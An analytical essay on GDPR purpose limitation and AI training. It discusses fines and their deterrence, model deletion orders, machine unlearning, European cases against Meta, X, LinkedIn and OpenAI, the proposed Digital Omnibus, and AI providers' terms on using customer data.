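Suppose 200 companies misuse personal data. Half disclose the data to others, and half misuse it only internally. If outsiders discover 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find 20 cases of disclosure and two of internal misuse. About 91% of the known cases would involve disclosure, although internal misuse was just as common. An authority that based its priorities on known cases would keep focusing on disclosure because it is easier to detect.

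The known cases also took years to emerge. Twitter misused security details for more than six years before it announced the problem, and OkCupid's transfer stayed hidden for about five years. Some misuses that are just as old probably remain undiscovered.

### Whether the penalties deter

A company that cares only about money will misuse data if its expected gain is larger than its expected penalty. If G is the gain, p the chance of having to pay and F the penalty, misuse is unprofitable only if:

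p × F > G

Twitter's penalty was $150 million for 140 million users, or about $1.07 per user. Twitter has never published how much it gained, and the FTC said only that the advertisements earned the company many millions. For scale, Twitter's annual reports put its advertising revenue for 2014 to 2018 at about $10.2 billion.

| Chance of paying the penalty | Expected penalty per user | Share of 2014–18 advertising revenue |
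|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.07 | 1.5% |
| 50% | $0.54 | 0.7% |
| 10% | $0.11 | 0.15% |

If Twitter had a 10% chance of paying the penalty, the misuse would have been worthwhile if it raised those revenues by more than about 0.15% at no extra cost. That is a small increase for a company that sells targeted advertising, and a phone number is a good way to match a person to an advertiser's list. The real threshold was slightly lower because Twitter also used the data in parts of 2013 and 2019, and those revenues don't include that time.

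Delay further reduces the penalty's value. Twitter earned the money around 2016 on average and paid in 2022. Assuming an 8% annual return, $1.07 paid in 2022 was worth about $0.67 in 2016. Twitter also paid less than it might have expected. The Record's *Twitter fined $150 million by FTC for alleged privacy violations* (2022) reports that the company warned shareholders in 2020 of a possible $250 million cost.

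GM's case provides a better estimate of the gain. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from the two brokers nationwide. About 12% of Americans live in California, so if Californians accounted for the same share of the sales, GM earned about $2.4 million from their data. On that assumption, California's $12.75 million penalty was more than five times the gain, and selling Californians' data would have been profitable only if the chance of a penalty was below about 19%. But the penalty was less than two-thirds of GM's nationwide earnings from the brokers, so GM could still come out ahead overall if too few other states also penalized it.

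The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, which is why OkCupid paid nothing. It could fine Facebook and Twitter for breaking earlier orders, and Amazon under a law on children's privacy. If there is no fine, a higher chance of detection does little to deter a company, although the company may still lose customers and pay lawyers.

Even a large fine does little to deter a company that can avoid paying it. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs that people had posted on websites and social networks for other reasons, and built a search engine that lets police identify strangers by their faces. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Italian authority found that Clearview had violated purpose limitation, among other principles.

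Clearview is based in the United States, has no office in the EU and says that EU law does not apply to it. It had apparently paid none of these fines by late 2025. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which might work better than fining the company if they want to travel to Europe. It also warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could face fines, which it can enforce within the Netherlands.

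These companies faced more than fines. Facebook's order requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify the company's compliance personally, and the FTC (2019) says that a false certificate could bring civil and criminal penalties. The threat of prison may deter a manager who would risk a fine paid with shareholders' money. The $5 billion fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the FTC argued that a court would probably not have awarded more. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

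The formula also assumes that companies misuse data deliberately. If Twitter's misuse really was an accident, its managers never weighed the gain against the penalty, but a likely fine could still have persuaded them to spend more to prevent accidents. If better software reduced the chance of a $150 million penalty from 50% to 10%, it would be worth up to $60 million to the company. The fine would then deter carelessness even if it was too small to deter deliberate misuse.

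### Orders to destroy models

A company that pays a fine can keep whatever it has built from the data. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires the company to destroy both the unlawfully used data and the models built from them. The order removes some of the company's gain directly, so the FTC can use it even when the agency has no power to impose a fine.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company took millions of images of faces from users' photographs and combined them with public datasets to train facial recognition software, which it offered to other businesses. NBC News reported this in 2019. The FTC charged the company with misleading users about when it applied facial recognition to their photographs, and with keeping photographs after users deactivated their accounts.

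The 2021 order required Everalbum to delete three things:

- photographs and videos from deactivated accounts;
- numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without the users' express consent;
- any model or algorithm that it had developed wholly or partly with users' facial data.

Everalbum had also used public images, but because of the words "or partly" it could not keep a model on the ground that most of the training data were lawful. The company, by then renamed Paravision, said that its newest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users, so it probably lost little by destroying the older ones.

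WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC said WW had collected children's data without properly notifying their parents or getting parental consent. Children could get around the age check by claiming to be at least 13, and hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. In 2022 WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the unlawfully collected data and destroy any models or algorithms built from it. WW's violation was in how it collected the data, which shows that the FTC can use this remedy even when a company hasn't changed the purpose for which it uses data.

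The FTC checks compliance mostly through documents. Everalbum and WW each had to confirm the required deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand further records, but neither order provided for a technical test that would find a hidden copy. A false statement is risky if former employees know it is false.

Amazon's settlement was narrower. The company had kept children's recordings partly because they helped Alexa understand children's speech, which differs from adults'. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and not to use the data covered by the order to improve its products. It did not have to destroy Alexa's speech recognition, so it may have kept some of the benefit of the recordings. Destroying the system would have taken a service away from millions of people over recordings that were only part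 of the training data.

The Next Web reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted OkCupid's photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. This was more than 11 years after Clarifai received the photographs, and the company did not say how long it had used the models. They may have been worth very little by then, because companies now often replace AI models within a year. A deletion order that takes several years will usually destroy something its owner no longer needs.

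### Removing data from a large model

Destroying a whole model is a simple remedy if the model depends mainly on unlawful data, but a large language model learns from billions of documents, of which perhaps only a few are unlawful. Deleting the stored copies of those documents doesn't remove their effect on the model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that effect without retraining the model from scratch.

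Some calculations are easy to reverse. If a shop knows that the average of ten purchases is £50 and must remove one of £95, the average of the other nine is (10 × 50 − 95) / 9 = £45. Training a language model is different, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. In its simplest form, a training step is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, xₜ)

θₜ is the model's parameters before the step, and xₜ is the data used in it. The gradient, ∇L, measures how changing each parameter would affect the model's error on those data, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If an unlawful document affected step 1,000, it also changed the starting parameters for every later step, so reversing only the adjustment at step 1,000 would leave those later effects in place.

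The only generally reliable method is to retrain the model without the document. A company that saved copies of the model during training can restart from the last one made before training reached the document, but this avoids little retraining if the document came early. For a large model, retraining may cost many millions of dollars.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts called shards. The company trains one model on each shard and combines their predictions. When it has to remove a document, it retrains only the model for the shard that contained it. With 20 equal shards, this takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But each model learns from much less data, which can make the predictions worse. Developers also don't normally build large language models this way.

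The saving also disappears when many people's data are spread across the shards. If 100 people each have one document in a randomly chosen shard, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The company would almost certainly have to retrain nearly all 20 models. It could avoid this by putting all the data from one app in the same shard, so that a ruling against that app would affect only one model. It would then have to track where its data came from, which purpose limitation already gives it reason to do.

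Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model until it performs badly on the unwanted documents but still well on others. They may hide knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after compressing them by storing their parameters less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards. Unlearning had changed many parameters so little that they rounded to the same values as before. For example, a parameter changed from 0.31 to 0.33 still rounds to 0.3.

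A regulator would have trouble checking any of these methods from outside. Membership tests miss most of the individual documents a model trained on, so a negative result after unlearning proves little. A company could also add a filter that stops the model from repeating a document but leaves the document's influence on the parameters intact. Records of a new training run that excluded the data would be better evidence, especially if an auditor could repeat parts of the run. But the records wouldn't account for copies that customers had downloaded or for other models trained on the first one's outputs.

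An authority that finds a small amount of unlawful data in a large model therefore has a difficult choice. If it orders the company to destroy the model, the cost may be out of proportion to the breach, and people who rely on the model will suffer. If it never orders destruction, companies can protect themselves by mixing unlawful data into models that are too valuable to destroy. A reasonable compromise would be to let the company keep the model until a fixed date, require it to exclude the data from the next one, and confiscate its estimated gains from the data in the meantime. The company would then have no reason to delay the case, although someone would still have to estimate how much the unlawful data had improved the model.

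## Training AI models on personal data

Unlawful data are very hard to remove from a finished model. It therefore matters whether an authority acts before training, when a company can still leave the data out, or afterwards, when the company may already be selling the model.

Training also makes it harder to say for what purpose data was collected. Suppose a mother asks in a public social network post whether anyone can recommend a speech therapist for her son. The network stores the post to show it to other users. It may also list the post in search results, give it to researchers who study how people seek advice, and copy it into a language model's training data.

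Search and advertising have recognisable end uses, but a general-purpose model may translate letters, write computer code, answer medical questions and rank job applicants, often for customers who sign up long after training. The network may not have planned to train a model when it collected the post, and even when it trains one, it can't know everything the model will do. A spam filter is much easier to regulate because the company trains it for the same purpose it later uses it for.

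Applying the compatibility factors to AI training gives no clear result. A model that helps a social network's users write posts has some link with the original service. But someone who posted in 2012 could hardly have expected the network to train a chatbot on the post, and so would have had no reason to object at the time.

### How specific a training purpose must be

The main European guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and replaced the Article 29 Working Party. Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, asked for the opinion in September 2024, and the EDPB adopted it that December.

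The EDPB says that a developer should first identify which activity it is describing, since collecting data, training a model and offering it to customers may or may not share a purpose. Authorities should then expect some detail about the type of model, what it should be able to do, and anything the developer already knows about its later use, such as whether it will be sold or kept for the developer's own staff, and whether the aim is mainly research or commerce.

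The EDPB says in its opinion that the compatibility test may be relevant and that authorities should assess whether it applies, but it does not analyse the test. This is a large gap for a social network or an email provider, because such a company already holds its users' data and has to justify a change of purpose.

Slides by France's data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), distinguish systems with a known use from general-purpose ones. If a developer knows the use from the start, and that use is specific, explicit and legitimate, the CNIL accepts that the purpose of development is too. For a general-purpose system, the CNIL asks in *AI system development* for the type of system, such as a large language model, and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. It also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions the developer has excluded by design.

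The CNIL rejects some purposes as too vague, including "development of a generative AI model", which omits the model's capabilities, and developing a model "to identify a person's age", which omits the type of model. Although the second describes a use quite precisely, estimating age from a photograph involves different data and risks from estimating it from someone's writing.

A company could probably satisfy the CNIL by writing that it is training a large language model to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code. That describes what the model can do but barely limits what anyone may do with it, since summarising documents could mean summarising a novel or a stack of job applications. Biega and Finck's complaint that careful wording hardly restricts a company applies most strongly here. The list of excluded functions is more useful. If a developer says it has removed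 the model's ability to identify people from photographs, anyone with access to the model can test that.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, consulted on five subjects, including purpose limitation, before publishing its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). According to *The Law and AI*, a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, the ICO holds that developers who reuse personal data for training must ensure the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It also holds that developing a generative model and developing an application based on it are different purposes, whereas the European Data Protection Board says this depends on the facts of each case.

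The British approach has an advantage for general-purpose models because it lets a developer describe the training in fairly broad terms, but requires a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model to specify and justify that use separately. It helps the mother who asked about a speech therapist less, because the model has already been trained on her post by the time the company has to justify its use.

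In its reply to the ICO's consultation, the law firm Cripps called purpose limitation extremely important but argued that the "old (twentieth century) way" of applying it can't work for generative AI, because the model responds to unpredictable requests. This is a fair objection to requiring a complete list of uses before training. But however unpredictable the requests, a developer can always say where its training data came from and what it told the people concerned.

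### When the model itself is personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR, including its purpose rule, applies to storing, selling and running the model. Otherwise, the purpose rule stops applying when training ends.

Regulators have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store none, because they hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Five months later the EDPB said that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model is personal data if somebody could extract information about an identifiable person from it by means reasonably likely to be used.

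The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for any person in the training data, both that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and that a query would return it, intentionally or not. Some models fail this test by design, such as one trained on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

The EDPB does not say how small a risk must be to count as "insignificant", which matters a great deal for models trained on data about huge numbers of people. Suppose a model learned from posts by 100 million people, and each had a one-in-a-million chance that somebody could extract their details. Each person could reasonably call that risk negligible, but on average the model would still expose 100 of them. The test is also demanding because the risk must be insignificant "for any data subject". Famous people appear in the training data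 thousands of times, so a chatbot that can output a politician's date of birth probably fails the test even if it reveals almost nothing about anyone else.

A company that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim. The EDPB wants authorities to look at how the company chose and filtered its data and how well the model resisted known attacks, including membership inference. Resisting the attacks that were tested doesn't show that the model would resist others. If an authority can't confirm from the evidence that the company took effective measures, it may conclude that the company has failed to demonstrate compliance.

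A model that only employees can query may need less testing than one the public can download. The CNIL suggests "robust filters" in the system around the model to prevent the processing of personal data. A filter can stop a hosted chatbot from reciting an address, but it doesn't help once someone has a copy of the model without the filter.

A model that memorises little of its training data is better for privacy and more likely to be anonymous, but it gives outsiders less evidence of what the company trained on. A company that trained unlawfully and then suppressed memorisation well could both evade outside tests and keep the finished model outside the GDPR.

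According to the EDPB, if a model trained unlawfully still contains personal data and the company that trained it goes on to use it, the original breach may make that use unlawful too, depending on the facts. Another company that acquires the model should check where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. But if the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. An authority can still punish the training itself, and can order the model erased where this is proportionate.

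### Grok, Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI

European authorities have intervened against four well-known companies over training AI models on personal data. Only one of the companies had not yet begun training on the disputed data when the authorities intervened.

| Company | Timing | What the intervention achieved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Before training on EU users' posts | A pause of nearly a year | Training from May 2025, with more safeguards; a Cologne court refused to stop it |
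| X (Grok) | After training had begun | A permanent undertaking not to use certain posts | A formal Irish inquiry, opened in April 2025 |
| LinkedIn | After training had begun in the UK | A suspension for UK users | Training on UK and EU users' data from November 2025, unless they objected |
| OpenAI | After training and launch | A temporary ban in Italy, changes to ChatGPT, a €15 million fine | A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 |

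In spring 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would soon train AI models on their public posts. After discussions with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), it agreed in June to delay the training. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Meta used the pause to improve its notices and its process for objecting, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. Its dealings with Meta also led the DPC to ask for the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) opinion.

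Meta planned to start the training on 27 May 2025. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction, and on 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it. The court's provisional view was that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if it needs them for a legitimate aim and people's rights do not outweigh that aim. The court took this view partly because Meta would use only public posts, would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and had told users how to object or make their posts private. It also noted that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had not acted to stop the training.

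German law allows no ordinary appeal against such a judgment in urgent proceedings, so the refusal was final. But the court had made only a summary assessment, and a full trial could reach a different result. The refusal mattered more than its provisional status suggests, because Meta could start training four days later, and a later ruling against Meta would raise the problem of removing the data.

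X began training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts in May 2024 without first telling them, and did not give them a setting to opt out until July. In August the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order. X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time that a lead authority, the one responsible for a company across the EU, had used such powers over AI. The commitment covered only the posts, so X did not have to destroy any version of Grok already trained on them.

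LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, turned on AI training by default for users in Britain and many other countries in 2024, but not in the EU. After the ICO raised concerns that September, LinkedIn suspended training on British users' data. A year later it announced that from 3 November 2025 it would train on British and EU users' data unless they objected. The Dutch data protection authority warned users to object before then, because they could not expect to get their data back out of a model. Some of the data had been on the site since 2003, when users would not have expected it to be used to train a chatbot.

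Italy's case against OpenAI took the longest and had the smallest result. According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision of Italy's data protection authority, the inquiry began with press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Chiara (2025) explains that the authority lifted the ban on conditions that included publishing a privacy policy. OpenAI also added a way to object to training and an age check.

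In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before training began. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether that finding was right.

The court reasoned that the Italian authority no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base. The court held that the Italian authority should then have transferred its unfinished case to the DPC.

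The Italian authority had replied that the rule covers only continuing breaches, and that the breaches it punished were already over. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026), the court also thought the distinction would create too much uncertainty, since a judge would have to examine the breaches just to decide who could investigate them. PPC Land also reports that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

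*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the ruling, disputes this and doubts whether Ireland gained any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If it did not, nobody may be able to punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT. The commentary also points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under investigation by about a dozen European authorities, could end every pending case against it by opening an EU office a month before a fine. The court's rule is simpler to apply, but it gives a company under investigation a strong reason to open an office. No further appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

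The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the annulled fine the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. It also argues that authorities achieved a good deal without fines, and the changes at Meta and OpenAI support that. But the four cases give companies the wrong incentive. Meta lost almost a year because it announced its plan in advance and the DPC stepped in, while OpenAI trained first and has paid no fine in Europe for it. An authority can act before training only if it knows of the plan, and at present it usually learns of it from the company.

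### The EU's proposed rule for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would, among other changes, write AI training into the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the current GDPR still applies. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then have to negotiate a common text.

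Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main provision, Article 88bis, which would let a company process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when it develops or operates an AI system or model. Whichever legal basis it used, the company would have to apply safeguards and respect people's right to object. Sensitive data, such as data about health, could be present only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from other companies.

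The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as simplification, and there is a reasonable case for that. A developer can't realistically ask for consent from everyone whose name appears on a public web page. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and the EDPB accepts that they sometimes can, but each must defend its choice before authorities that disagree about the details. PPC Land cites an analysis of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions that found deep disagreement about the legal bases for training, despite an apparent consensus. It also cites an estimate by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, that the GDPR adds about 20% to European firms' data costs compared with those of American firms.

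noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". The campaign group, which Max Schrems founded, says that companies could use almost everything they have collected over decades, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It considers the promised safeguards empty because the GDPR already requires them. It also expects the largest companies to benefit most, since few European firms hold as much data or have as much capital.

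noyb says that the text automatically assumes that a company's interest prevails. Cornelißen says that the company must still weigh its interest against people's rights, because this is part of the legal basis that the new article refers to. Cornelißen's reading fits the reported wording better. noyb's fear is still plausible, since a judge might take an express permission for AI as a sign that legislators had already done most of the weighing. The two also disagree about the vote. noyb lists Germany among the supporters, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. By Cornelißen's account, Germany's main complaint was about protecting trade secrets.

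Both sides' summaries leave unclear what would happen to purpose limitation. A legal basis and a compatible purpose are separate requirements, so a social network with a legitimate interest in training might still have to show that training was compatible with the reason it collected its users' posts. Companies will probably argue that a law written for AI satisfies both requirements. Parliament could prevent years of litigation by specifying whether it does.

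Under another of the Council's changes, which could matter as much, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people in it. A network could then pseudonymise its users' posts and supply them to a developer, which could claim that the GDPR, including its purpose rule, did not apply to the posts. That claim would often be wrong, because people reveal who they are in what they write, but someone would have to check the posts to find out.

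### From a research dataset to a product

The GDPR treats reusing personal data for research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, if there are safeguards. A dataset that researchers collect on those terms can still end up in a commercial product, often without anyone openly breaking a promise.

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, gathered from the web for academic research on face recognition. Some of the people were journalists and activists, not celebrities. Companies that sold face recognition also used the collection. Microsoft withdrew it in 2019, but copies remained in circulation. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that used this collection or one of two other image datasets. It found that researchers kept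 using withdrawn datasets, and that people released models trained on non-commercial datasets under licences that allowed commercial use.

A research-only restriction on photographs disappears when a model trained on them is released under an open licence. The researcher who trains the model respects the restriction, then publishes the model, which contains no photographs. A company that builds the model into a door lock never uses the original dataset and may not know that it existed.

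Data reached image generators by a similar route. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, compiled a dataset of billions of links to online images with their captions and published it for research. University researchers in Munich and two companies used it to develop Stable Diffusion. One of the companies, Stability AI, had paid for much of the computing and sold access to the model. In 2022 an artist found that the dataset included links to photographs her doctor had taken for her medical file. She had agreed to their use in her treatment, and the purpose had changed several times between that and training a commercial image generator.

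The favourable treatment of research covers the researchers' own work. A company that downloads the dataset becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. But if it takes only the model, and the model is anonymous, then by the EDPB's reasoning the GDPR does not apply to the model. The Commission's original omnibus proposal would let more projects use this route, because it defines scientific research so that it can also serve a commercial interest. That may be sensible for a drug company running a clinical study, but it would make it even harder to tell research from product development.

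### Binding the model to its purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, want to close this gap by regulating the model as well as the data. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), they propose requiring anyone who trains a model to define its purpose, and legally restricting the model's use to that purpose. The restriction would apply even if the model contained no personal data.

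Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise depression from recordings of patients' voices. The patients agreed to medical research, and nobody can recover their recordings from the finished model. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on calls from people who want life insurance. This doesn't directly harm the patients, but it harms the callers, who were not in the training data and whom the patients' consent was not meant to protect. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier list insurance scoring and screening job applicants among the reuses that worry them.

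Under current law, the insurer would need a legal basis for analysing the callers' voices, and the rules on health data would make one difficult to establish. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think that such rules come too late. In their view, possessing a trained model gives its owner power over people, because the owner can infer things about anyone, and the law should aim to prevent that risk in advance. Their proposal would make the insurer's use unlawful from the start, because the hospital trained the model for medical research.

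This restriction is hard to apply to general-purpose models. If a developer may state the purpose as "answering users' requests", the restriction has no effect. If the developer must list every permitted use, the list will either be very long or exclude harmless uses that nobody thought of. Regulators could apply the rule strictly to narrow models, such as the one for depression, and require a separate purpose for each application built on a general-purpose model, as the ICO already does for data. The EU's AI Act provides a partial precedent. Under the Act, a company that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's legal duties.

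This answer weakens as general-purpose models improve. If a chatbot can judge from a transcript or recording whether someone sounds depressed, the insurer does not need the hospital's model, and a strict rule for narrow models would mostly burden hospitals.

Enforcement would be hard too, because a doctor and an insurer could send the same recording to the same model and get the same score. A developer that hosts the model can identify its customers and log their requests, but the log may not show which purpose a request served. If the insurer has downloaded the model, the developer can't see its requests at all. Labels like those in Meta's Policy Zones would not help either, because they work only while the model stays inside systems that check them.

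An authority would do better to examine the decisions than the model. An insurer that prices policies by voice has to store the scores, link them to premiums and explain its pricing to somebody, which leaves evidence for an inspector. Legislators could target such decisions more directly by banning insurers from using voice analysis in pricing, much as California bans the use of driving data. The ban would apply whichever model the insurer used and whatever its developer had written about it. Legislators would still have to anticipate the harmful use, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would not require, at least for models with a purpose narrow enough to enforce.

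## Fine-tuning on user and customer data

Users type new text into an AI company's chatbot every day, so the company can collect people's words without searching the web. Suppose a man asks the chatbot to help him contest a parking fine he got while in hospital for dialysis. The company now has a record that contains his name, his car's registration number and a fact about his health, and it can use that one record in at least seven ways.

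| Use | What the company does | First separate trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Runs the text through the model to write the letter | None beyond the stored conversation |
| Memory | Saves a fact, such as "has dialysis on Tuesdays", for later chats | The saved fact |
| Abuse detection | Scores the text for signs of fraud or other misuse | The score |
| Human review | Shows the conversation to a person who rates the reply | A copy in the reviewers' queue and an entry in an access log |
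| Evaluation | Gives the same request to a new model to see how well it does | A test set and the new model's results |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a model to imitate a good reply | An exported dataset, then a training job |
| Reinforcement learning | Has a model write several new replies and rewards the better ones | A list of requests, the scored replies, then a training job |

Training usually first becomes visible when a program exports many people's conversations into one dataset. Meta's Policy Zones is also meant to control this step. OpenAI already keeps some of these records separate for business customers who connect their software to its models through an API. Its documentation distinguishes abuse monitoring logs from "application state", the data a feature needs to work, and gives fine-tuning jobs and evaluations their own storage rules.

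According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the company's software flags a consumer chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. An auditor in the fifth year could learn that the software had judged the parking letter harmful, but could no longer read the letter to check that judgment.

Removing names makes tracing harder too. Anthropic keeps chats for training in a "de-identified format", but also promises that once a user turns training off, it won't use their earlier chats in future training. To keep that promise, it needs some way to find that user's chats in a collection that no longer names them. An auditor should ask what links the chats to the user. If there is such a link, the chats are only pseudonymised, and the GDPR still applies to them.

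Reinforcement learning may leave the least evidence in the finished model. The company might use only the man's request and reward the model for its own new replies. Training then need not raise the probability of anything he wrote, so membership tests would probably do even worse than they do on ordinary training data.

### When a supplier trains for itself

Suppose a housing charity uses an AI supplier's model to answer tenants' questions. The charity is the controller, and the supplier is its processor. If the charity asks the supplier to fine-tune a version of the model on 5,000 of the charity's past conversations, for the charity's use only, the supplier can do so and remain a processor.

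The supplier could run the same code on the same 5,000 conversations to improve the model it sells to everyone. If a processor breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing for itself, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing, though it remains a processor for the rest. The European Data Protection Board says an authority may also punish it for going beyond the customer's instructions.

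As a controller, the supplier needs its own legal basis for training, such as legitimate interests, and generally has to inform the tenants, who may never have heard of the supplier. Agreeing to the training in its contract isn't enough for the charity, because it would then be disclosing tenants' data to another controller for a new purpose and would have to show that this was compatible with giving housing advice.

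Sweden's data protection authority reached a similar view in a 2026 report on fine-tuning. It held that a supplier is generally a controller when it fine-tunes with personal data to develop its own product, and typically a processor when it follows a customer's instructions, according to GRC Report's *Swedish Privacy Regulator Takes on One of AI’s Most Persistent GDPR Questions*. The law firm Fylgia (2026) warns that a standard contract that defines the supplier as a processor for everything may therefore not be enough.

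A company can be both a processor and a controller for a single request. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google handled paying customers' prompts and replies as a processor, but placed usage details, including which safety filters a request had triggered, under separate terms between controllers.

An auditor can't determine the supplier's role from the training code alone. The auditor would need to see who ordered the job, whose instructions were followed and which customers could use the resulting model. If the charity's conversations were used to train a model that other customers can use, the charity's written instructions should cover that use, and the supplier should be able to name its own legal basis.

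### What the main providers promise

The table compares the terms of three large providers. The consumer entries come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (last updated March 2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated October 2026), and Anthropic's current help pages. The Gemini API entries follow the 2024 terms, and the rule for paid use was still in force in April 2025.

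| Service | Trains on conversations by default? | Retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | No period given on the training page | Temporary chats are excluded |
| ChatGPT business plans and OpenAI API | No, unless the organisation opts in | API abuse logs: usually 30 days. Some features: until the customer deletes the data | Images flagged as possible child abuse; serious safety investigations |
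| Claude, personal accounts | Depends on a setting | Up to 5 years with training on; otherwise removed within 30 days of deletion | Flagged chats; feedback, kept for 5 years |
| Claude business plans and API | No | At least 30 days for the most capable models, with some temporary exemptions | Feedback |
| Gemini app, personal accounts | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours with the setting off | Reviewed chats and feedback, kept for up to 3 years |
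| Gemini API, paid | No | Brief storage; tuning data until the customer deletes the tuned model | Usage details under separate terms |
| Gemini API, free | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | No period given | Human reviewers may read prompts |

Businesses get much better terms than individuals, who have to find a setting to keep their data out of training. This is probably because businesses can negotiate and have secrets to protect.

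The settings also differ in how they treat earlier chats. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so if he turns training off the day after he writes the letter, the company may still train on the conversation in which he wrote it. Anthropic says it will also leave his earlier chats out of future training, but they stay in any training run already under way and in finished models. At Google, turning off "Keep activity" protects future chats, and he can delete the old ones himself, except for copies that human reviewers have already seen.

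Turning off the training setting does not stop all training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use flagged conversations to train the models that its safety team uses, whatever the user's setting. This exception makes sense because a fraudster would otherwise opt out and the company would learn nothing from the fraud. But an innocent letter that mentions drug doses could also trigger a flag. Google's settings also don't stop it from processing chats to create anonymised data, which it uses to improve its services.

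Users can share more than they intend when they give feedback. If the man clicks "thumbs down" because the chatbot cited the wrong parking regulation, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, including the part about dialysis, for up to five years and may train on it. With "Keep activity" off, feedback to Google can include the last 24 hours of his chats and any files in them.

The feedback button also causes a legal problem when people use it at work. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may do so if someone submits feedback. One employee of the housing charity could therefore release a tenant's conversation for training with a click, and it is doubtful that the charity has instructed anyone to do that. OpenAI's opt-in programme gives administrators more control by letting organisations decide for each project whether to share feedback, evaluation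 and fine-tuning data, or ordinary API traffic.

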